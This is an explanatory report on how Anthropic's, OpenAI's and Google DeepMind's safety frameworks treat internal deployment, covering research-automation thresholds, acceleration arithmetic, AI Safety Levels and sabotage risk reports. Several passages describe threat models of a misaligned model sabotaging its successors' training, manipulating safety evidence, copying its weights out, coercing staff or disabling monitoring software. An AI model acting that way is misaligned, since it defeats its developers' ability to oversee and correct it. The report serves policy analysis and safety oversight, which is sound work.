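# How AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Treat Internal Deployment

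## What safety frameworks are and how they can reach internal use

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three are voluntary and concern extreme harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Other company policies cover lesser harms.

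Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls an "if-then" structure. The Forum is an industry body to which all three companies belong. The developer describes a level of ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include automated filters on what the model will answer and protection against theft of the model.

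Developers began publishing these documents in late 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea that year. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September, and OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. The companies already had ordinary risk management, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that it may not be enough for dangers that have not yet appeared, because nobody has accident statistics for an ability that no model yet has. A threshold written in advance lets a company put off costly safeguards until a model needs them, and makes further delay harder. Anthropic's first policy even promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

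Only a few companies had published frameworks of this kind before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and each agreed to publish one. Four more companies joined later. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none. The twelve came from the three companies above and from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents.

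Developers designed most frameworks with public release in mind, but their own staff and automated agents use their strongest models first. These internal users may face fewer restrictions than customers do. Anthropic tells developers to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" once models can automate research. Internal users may also have access to the systems that build the next model. With that access, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had regarded internal deployments and its leading training runs as its highest-risk work, because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

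### Where deployment begins

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves gradually from one stage to the next.

In training, a model first learns from a large body of data and then practises tasks by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a numerical reward for good results. The practice can involve running code and using tools, so the model may be acting on computers before any employee has given it a task. During training, the company saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. A small team gets access to a promising checkpoint and tests what it can do and how it behaves. If the results are good, more employees get access. Engineers have the model write code, researchers give it experiments, and agents (programs in which the model works through a long task by itself) run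 for long stretches without anyone watching each step. A few trusted outsiders may try it next. Finally, the company offers the model to customers or keeps it for internal use.

On a narrow reading, "deployment" means only external deployment, which is making the model available to customers, partners or the public. Everything earlier counts as development. On a broad reading, deployment begins when staff or agents start using the model for work, so it includes internal deployment, which is use inside the company that built the model, whether or not the company ever releases it. In the narrow sense, a model that is only ever used internally is never "deployed", so the company would never have to fulfil a promise to do something "before deployment".

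In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that models reaching its "High" level of capability would have adequate safeguards before deployment. Taken alone, that promise would allow the whole staff to use such a model without those safeguards, unless "deployment" includes internal use. For the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by also requiring safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

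Google treats internal deployment differently depending on the risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) made safeguards against misuse by outsiders a condition "only for external deployment, not further development", which left internal use in neither category. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly exempts internal use, applying the condition to external deployment, "not internal deployment or further development". For models that can greatly speed up AI research, the 2025 version also applied the condition to large-scale internal deployment, and the 2026 version also applies it to "high-risk internal deployment".

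"Large-scale internal deployment" is a compromise between the two readings, covering wide use across a company but not testing by a small team. Changing "large-scale" to "high-risk" makes the test how dangerous the use is, rather than how much staff and agents use the model. Use by a few agents with access to training systems could then count, while use by hundreds of employees to draft emails might not. Under both versions, someone at Google has to decide when use qualifies.

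### What to ask of a clause

A clause's effect on internal use depends on which models and uses it covers, what triggers it, what it then requires, and whom the company must tell.

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level covers models still under development, so its scope doesn't depend on how "deployment" is defined. Once a model is judged to have reached Critical, the rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders, reviews those safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. The public is served least well, because OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, which sets no date for a model that is only used internally.

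Anthropic now has nearly the opposite rule. If it determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those its published analyses cover, it must publish a new analysis within 30 days, so outsiders learn of the model without waiting for a release. The rule does not require staff to stop using the model in the meantime, and the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination.

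### Six routes to internal use

A framework can bind internal use even if it never uses the phrase "internal deployment". It can do so through an explicit clause on internal use, a research-automation threshold, a halt clause, security requirements for model weights, the timing of assessments or a reporting duty. These provisions differ considerably in what they would prevent.

An explicit clause about internal use is the easiest kind to find, but it may not restrict that use. Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision required any system open to general access under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the protections. For internal use, it required access controls and monitoring instead. Google's 2026 exemption for misuse risks is just as explicit, but it removes a requirement.

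A research-automation threshold is a capability threshold for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research. It inherently concerns internal use, because the research happens inside the company and safeguards that began at release would come too late. Six of the twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed automated AI research or self-improvement as a danger they cover: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The consequences of crossing the threshold vary. Google's 2025 framework called for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk has been reduced to an appropriate level.

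A halt clause is a promise to stop or limit work if a model reaches a threshold before adequate safeguards exist. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it surveyed and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the conditions for halting development clearly apply before release. Even these may leave a gap, because a promise to stop only further training would not prevent staff from using an earlier checkpoint of the model.

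Weight security means protecting the file of numbers that makes up a trained model from theft and tampering. Eleven of the twelve frameworks provide for it, more than have either kind of halt clause. It matters as soon as the file exists, and Google makes adequate security a condition of further development as well as of deployment. But weight security does little about what authorised staff and agents do with the model. Anthropic made a similar point in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. It explained that the danger at its research-automation threshold generally came from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage", which does not require theft.

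The timing of assessments determines whether a developer measures a model's dangerous abilities before its own staff start to rely on it. Google commits to a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, so internal use can begin before that assessment. It also runs lighter tests on various checkpoints after training runs, which may catch a large jump in ability sooner. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment, regardless of whether the model was released, after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in the efficiency of training methods.

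Finally, a reporting duty requires the company to tell someone about a model in internal use. The main example is Anthropic's Risk Report, a periodic public risk assessment that the company has required itself to publish since February 2026. Under the July version of this requirement, a report is due every three to six months and must cover at least any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Such a report doesn't directly prevent anything, but it gives outsiders something to check and requires executives to explain publicly why they went ahead with the deployment.

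### The versions from 2023 to 2026

Developers gave internal use more attention as they began to address risks from the model itself rather than from people misusing it. Anthropic added its research-automation threshold in October 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) then added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's change was the most abrupt. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman noted that the old text had one sentence on alignment, while the new one prominently included misalignment during internal deployment. He still thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

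Anthropic (2026) publishes a dated list of its framework's versions, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) lists the dates of Google's four versions. The table leaves out compliance documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to match Californian and European rules.

| Developer and version | Date | Bearing on internal use |
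|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause development as well as deployment if safeguards are not ready |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Access controls and monitoring for internal use under ASL-3; first research-automation threshold |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two research-automation thresholds in place of one |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider within the scope of ASL-3 security |
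| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; public Risk Reports begin |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research-automation threshold; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised rules for reports on single models between Risk Reports |
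| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research-automation threshold revised again; at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report |
| OpenAI beta | 18 December 2023 | Limits on deployment or development by level of risk; one sentence on alignment |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Misalignment during internal deployment covered; safeguards during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Thresholds for autonomy and for machine-learning research |
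| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Deceptive alignment added, with approaches to detecting and monitoring it |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Research-automation safeguards extended to large-scale internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | "High-risk" in place of "large-scale"; internal use exempt from misuse safeguards |

Anthropic's version 3.4 is the newest of the fifteen. Google still listed version 3.1 as its latest in late September 2026, Rijo reported, and the contents of its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), still follow that version's categories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest in force and the most likely to change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment. In September, it applied the framework to Astra, the first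 model it has placed at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would apply before any employee used the model.

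## Research-automation thresholds as the trigger

Most of the dangers that safety frameworks cover involve an outsider. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon becomes dangerous when a customer gets past its filters or a thief takes its weights, and safeguards that start at release cover much of that risk. But a model that can do AI research is most useful to the developer that built it, which already has the code, the computing clusters and the half-finished next model. The developer could have the model working on all three for months before releasing it.

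### Why release comes too late

METR made an early version of this argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It said that testing a model just before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. An agent working inside the company could sabotage later AI research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR noted that society requires pathogen researchers and nuclear developers to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys their work, and it wanted the same for AI that could automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons. It also thought secrecy made matters worse, because a company that announces a model only at release exposes the public to a risk they don't know about and haven't agreed to.

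The comparison with pathogens works well for the risk that a model escapes or is stolen, but less well for the risk that it speeds up AI research too much, since a model could do that while doing exactly what its developer wants.

A company with a model that can do AI research has strong reasons to use it on its own research first. If the research then goes faster, the next model arrives sooner and is even better at research. Other dangerous abilities also arrive sooner, and Anthropic warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Testing a model and building safeguards still take time, and OpenAI fears that a major acceleration would leave its current oversight practices unable to identify and reduce new risks. By then, AI systems may also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, so Anthropic wants assessors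 to consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. All of this could happen before any customer has access to the model.

The weakest step in the argument is from faster research to faster progress. Training and experiments need computing power, and a model that writes code quickly does not produce more chips. It therefore matters how much acceleration a company counts as dangerous and how it measures that acceleration.

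### The definitions side by side

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. It had one for autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted that threshold to a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing and faster preparation but does not automatically bring in stronger safeguards. It had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it originally had in mind, did not require its ASL-3 standard. In the same revision, it added the threshold for AI research, partly because advances might outpace its ability to evaluate them. It also thought that a model able to automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields.

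OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split up its "Model Autonomy" category. AI self-improvement became one of the framework's three tracked categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies further but does not yet consider ready for thresholds. OpenAI explained that self-improvement could cause a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track, and that it needed different tests. Both companies had moved from asking whether a model could survive on its own to asking whether it could speed up research, which it could do even if the company only used it internally.

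| Framework | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copying itself and keeping itself running; no research threshold |
| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | AI R&D | Significantly advancing AI development |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI R&D-5 | Dramatic acceleration: two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year |
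| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Automated R&D | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | Automated R&D | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant AI help |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated R&D | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest extended rate seen before AI contributed significantly |
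| OpenAI 2 (2025) | High | An effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI 2 (2025) | Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | Acceleration level 1 | AI development speeds up substantially compared with historical rates because of the model |
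| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | Automation level 1 | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Some of these definitions concern whose work a model could do, and others concern how fast AI is improving. A company can test the first by giving the model tasks before most employees have access to it. The company can try to forecast the pace of progress, but can measure it only after months of use. Either kind of evidence can show that a model has reached the highest level in Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework.

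In 2025, Anthropic also considered both research thresholds ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, this test no longer worked, and Anthropic had difficulty ruling out AI R&D-4 itself.

### What doubling the rate means

Doubling the rate of progress is a much bigger change than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". These figures are not Anthropic's estimate of the real baseline.

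At the normal rate of 9× per year, two years of progress multiply to 81×. Doubling the rate means making that progress in one year, so it requires an effective scaleup of about 81×, not 18×. A scaleup of 18× would equal only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* in a normal year, it grows by a factor of *g* to the power *s* in a year at *s* times the normal rate. An observed yearly growth factor of *G* therefore implies a speed-up *s* equal to log *G* divided by log *g*.

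The 2025 policy used estimates of real trends. Anthropic assumed that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 4.2× a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8× a year. By its own informal estimate, improvements made after the initial training added another 3×. Together, these multiply to about 35× a year. Two years of progress at that rate would be 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×. An 81× year would be double the normal rate of progress if a normal year is 9×, but only about 1.2 times the normal rate if a normal year is 35×.

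The same arithmetic shows why doubling researchers' output does not double progress. Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive, and this doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3× a year to 9×. Computing power still grows 3×, so the total is 27×, or a year and a half of normal progress in one year. Doubling overall progress would mean reaching 81×. With computing power still growing 3×, algorithms would have to improve 27× in a year, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress.

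Even this example probably overstates the researchers' contribution, since twice as much research labour is likely to yield less than twice the algorithmic progress. Experiments compete for the same computing power, and the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic warns more generally in a footnote that doubling inputs "does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

A company could therefore hand much of its research to models without reaching the threshold, and Anthropic's July 2026 revision made this more likely. The April wording compared the actual rate of progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress without AI had slowed from 9× a year to 3×, which is half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale, and models had brought it back up to 9×. The models would have doubled the rate, so the April threshold could be met. Under the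 July wording, progress must also be twice as fast as in Anthropic's fastest period of at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. If progress in that period ran at 9× a year, the company would now need 81×.

Anthropic said it wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the existing trend might continue. Anthropic also said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

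The July wording is a reasonable definition of runaway acceleration, but it is weaker as a trigger for safeguards on internal use. The models in the example account for half of the company's progress and have just as much opportunity to tamper with their successors as they would in a company that was speeding up.

### Which threshold comes first

OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger acceleration. Progress must be five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. As an example, OpenAI describes a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, taking four weeks. At the 2024 rate, it would have taken about twenty weeks.

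The table applies Anthropic's example of a 9× year to each pace.

| Pace compared with normal | Effective scaleup in a year | Normal progress covered in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 9× | 6 months |
| 1.5× (algorithmic progress doubles, computing power grows as before) | 27× | 9 months |
| 2× (Anthropic's threshold) | 81× | 1 year |
| 5× (OpenAI's Critical level) | About 59,000× | 2.5 years |

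If progress speeds up gradually, a company will pass Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects, while OpenAI's test of pace requires several months of actual acceleration. A critical essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, takes "several months" to mean six and concludes that roughly three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the test is met, though six months at 5× works out to two and a half years' worth. The essay also calls a pause at 5× unlikely and predicts a quick rise to 10× or 20×.

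The order could still be reversed because the companies use different baselines. The fastest stretch in Anthropic's records may have been faster than OpenAI's progress in 2024, but it would have to be more than two and a half times as fast for a doubling at Anthropic to exceed a fivefold acceleration at OpenAI.

OpenAI would also reach the Critical threshold if it built a superhuman research-scientist agent before any great acceleration showed up. The essay dismisses this indicator because a model that already does research better than the best humans gives little warning, and because OpenAI names no benchmark or method for recognising one. Anthropic's equivalent is more concrete, since it specifies a group of employees and a cost limit, but Anthropic still has to judge whether its models could replace those employees.

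So far, events fit the expected order. Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, and in the same month OpenAI rated its newest flagship model High, one level below Critical. The companies were judging different models by different methods, so these results only weakly confirm the order.

OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach than either. A model reaches it by helping each researcher as much as a good assistant would. This is a measure of research input, and by the arithmetic above, even doubling research output might raise the overall rate of progress by half or less. A company could therefore reach High without seeing any clear change in its pace of progress. OpenAI treats the level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security investments it will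 need at Critical.

Measuring the pace of progress is hard for both companies. The essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly algorithms for initial training improve. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or between about 6.3× and 1.8× a year. If computing power grows 3× a year, the combined improvement in a normal year could be anywhere from about 5× to 19×. On a logarithmic scale, a year with an observed 81× improvement might therefore be 2.6 times the normal rate or only 1.5 times, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether the pace had doubled.

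With that much uncertainty, a doubling is harder to detect than a fivefold acceleration, so Anthropic's earlier threshold is harder to measure than OpenAI's. The essay's author suspects that even OpenAI's threshold may lie within the margin of error, because recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning, reasoning and tool use, which researchers measure less precisely.

### How OpenAI has rated its models

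OpenAI publishes its ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, reached the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, although the company had rated that model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

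The September card describes five tests. The one closest to everyday research uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In six of the tasks, the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI considered this an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but still below its indicative threshold for High.

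In another test, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The score is the share of the original training time saved, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. The remaining tests cover writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, improving small open models within five hours, and solving 72 problems in the style of machine-learning competitions.

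These tasks are realistic, but OpenAI still has to judge whether the scores meet its definition of High, which is about the model's effect on every researcher at the company. A model could fix most bugs and still save little time if researchers had to check each fix. It could also fail at many of the tasks and still transform the work by running small experiments overnight. OpenAI cautions that speeding up a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate one at frontier scale.

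The tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI had introduced this set only with GPT-5.6. It did so because models were close to the maximum score on one older test, and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under test conditions.

Outsiders have had little part in these ratings. The essay on OpenAI's red line notes that in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. In the September card, the nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities and the security company Irregular tested its cyber abilities, but OpenAI reported only its own tests for self-improvement. The essay argues that an independent body should decide when a threshold has been reached. It also proposes a simpler threshold, under which development should halt when a model succeeds half the time on tasks that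 take a skilled human two months. METR already measures this task length, which it calls a time horizon. This threshold would be easier to check than a fivefold acceleration, but because it relies on a set of test tasks, it might miss a company that was speeding up by running thousands of agents on shorter tasks.

### What a single trigger misses

A model can be dangerous inside a company long before it can automate research. An employee could use a version without customer filters to plan an attack. A model that is mediocre at research could sabotage a safety test if it had access to the right files. A framework that relied only on a research-automation trigger would not cover either risk.

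GPT-6 Astra is an example of the gap. In September it was below even the High level for self-improvement, yet OpenAI concluded that its framework required safeguards for internal deployment because of the model's cyber abilities and its capacity to act autonomously. OpenAI had earlier announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Cyber ability has a separate trigger because a model good at hacking might break out of its isolated environments or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI notes that this could compromise its ability to track every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment once a model reaches High in cybersecurity. Its entry for High self-improvement lists only security controls, so the cyber threshold affects internal use earlier than the research threshold.

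Anthropic covers sabotage by less capable models in a separate entry, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The entry applies to models that a company relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and deceive people. Such a model meets the threshold if it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside major AI companies. Because the threshold depends on use and access as well as ability, a model could reach it without further training when its developer gives it more permissions.

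These additional triggers address much of the objection. The research threshold is still needed for the problem of speed, which neither a hacking test nor a list of permissions would reveal. A company that applied its strictest research safeguards to every coding assistant would also take on a heavy burden for little benefit. Anthropic accepts that its threshold may be reached too late for some purposes, and suggests that earlier or more easily measured ones could trigger milder safeguards.

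The reply is less convincing for misuse by insiders. At High biological capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. Google, as described above, exempts internal use from the equivalent condition. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include access controls for trusted users who are exempt from its filters. But Anthropic makes its broader recommendation only under automated research, where it says that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers should be unable to get around the company's usage rules. A model far below that level may be enough to help an employee with a weapon.

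Anthropic also tests for less than the threshold covers. The definition includes research in energy, robotics and weapons development, where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to its models' current strengths. Its evaluations might therefore miss a model that meets the definition because it could automate weapons research, but could not automate AI research.

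## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025: safeguards tied to AI Safety Levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, which require stricter precautions at each level. In its first policy, Anthropic gave a chess program and a 2018 language model as examples of ASL-1. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, which was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

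Each level had two parts. The security standard, which Anthropic first called containment measures, applied to possessing a model and mainly protected its weights from theft. The deployment standard applied to using the model.

At first, a model that reached ASL-3 for any reason needed both the ASL-3 deployment standard and the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, separated the two. "ASL" now referred only to the safeguards, and Anthropic specified which standard it would strengthen for each capability threshold. A model that reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons needed both ASL-3 standards. A model that reached the threshold for AI research needed only stronger security, so the ability to automate research did not by itself require stricter rules on how people used the model.

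### What the deployment standard required of staff

The deployment standard covered Anthropic's own staff. In version 1.0, Anthropic headed its column of deployment measures "Required for internal/external use" and listed misuse by "compromised or malicious" insiders among the risks. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic defined the standard as measures for safe use by both customers and "internal users (i.e., our employees)".

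Version 1.0 had the more specific rules. At ASL-3, Anthropic would run automated misuse detection on internal use, which expressly included red-teaming, reinforcement learning and other research. It would keep all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and monitor these logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions".

These rules were not fully consistent. Anthropic also required expert red-teaming as a condition of producing outputs from an ASL-3 model, "externally or internally". Read literally, this requirement barred staff from using the model until it had passed red-teaming, which itself required using the model.

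Version 2.0 solved this by requiring access controls and monitoring instead of red-teaming for internal use. The same exemption covered safety testing and use by trusted outsiders. Exempting testing made sense. To find out how much a model could help someone build a weapon, a company has to test a version that doesn't refuse, because someone who stole the model could train the refusals away. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested several "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety training, so some employees work with a more dangerous version than any customer can get.

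For these exempt uses, Anthropic had to set criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Those controls "could include" vetting, access controls, monitoring, stored logs and incident plans, but no single one was mandatory. This requirement doesn't mention employees, and only the policy's changelog puts internal use in the same category. The non-binding plans that Anthropic published at the time described vetting for "potential partners".

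The rewrite also removed some protections. It dropped the fixed 30-day period and the explicit promise to watch for AI systems acting on their own. Anthropic had earlier promised to document and test a procedure for "restricting internal model access", but the new list of emergency procedures mentioned only restricting access to deployed models. None of the dropped ASL-3 rules had taken effect, because all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 in May 2025.

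The deployment standard therefore applied to staff use, but mainly to guard against misuse by people. Anthropic judged its ASL-3 measures by whether they could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. An agent that tampered with code unprompted was a different problem. Anthropic mentioned the risk of an AI system subverting its operators' goals only as something the framework might need to address in future.

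### The affirmative case

Anthropic's main answer to that problem was the "affirmative case", which resembles a safety case and concerns the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals. The idea appeared in 2023 in a sketch of ASL-4. Anthropic wanted safety research to progress enough that it could argue its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic said only that it expected to require such a case at its research threshold.

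The case became a firm requirement in March 2025, when Anthropic split that threshold in two. If a model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, meaning it could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have to identify the "most immediate and relevant risks" from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would cover, as relevant, the model's capabilities, the evidence about its alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the reasoning connecting them. At AI R&D-5, the level for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic required at least enough security to prevent theft by states, but still said only that it expected to require a case.

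This version was easier to satisfy than the 2023 sketch because Anthropic could argue that its safeguards would catch a sabotage attempt, rather than that a model would never make one. This is a more realistic aim, since nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. But the argument depends on how the company uses and monitors the model in practice.

| Version | Safeguards for staff use at ASL-3 | Treatment of safety testing | Affirmative case |
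|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Automated detection, 30-day logs and monitoring of the logs | Same logging as other internal use | Sketched for ASL-4 |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Access controls and monitoring | Exempt from the red-teaming requirement, with alternative controls | Expected at the single research threshold |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Required at AI R&D-4, expected at AI R&D-5 |
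| 2.2 (May 2025) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Neither the duty to make an affirmative case nor the steps leading to it depended on release. Anthropic defined required safeguards as those it must implement "when a model reaches a Capability Threshold", and the affirmative case was one of them. Suppose Anthropic had trained a model that could do a junior researcher's job and kept it for internal use. The jump in effective compute would have required a full assessment, ideally within about a month. If the company could not show that the model was unlikely to reach AI R&D-4, it would have had to treat the model as having reached that threshold and make the affirmative case.

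Release mattered much more for what the public would learn. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model. In a footnote, it added that if it kept a model for training or "limited deployments", it would "likely" share the details of its evaluations with a US government body instead. An affirmative case for a purely internal model could therefore have gone unpublished.

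### The ruling on Claude Opus 4.6

In 2025, before it needed to, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot covered both internal and external use and argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report meeting the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5.

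The next such model was Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Three specialist teams tested it for dangerous abilities, and a separate team critiqued their findings. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then determined that the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold.

The usual tests could no longer rule the level out, because the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily do so. On one task, making low-level code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new set of supporting tools. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work.

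Anthropic instead asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the surrounding software. All 16 said no. They thought it struggled to manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, understand the company's priorities, revise its work in light of new information, and keep track of large codebases. But they estimated that it was already raising their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

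Anthropic described a "gray zone" in which the margin to the threshold was unclear, and considered it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future. On 10 February, it said that ruling out the level was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 that day, even though it had determined that the policy didn't require one.

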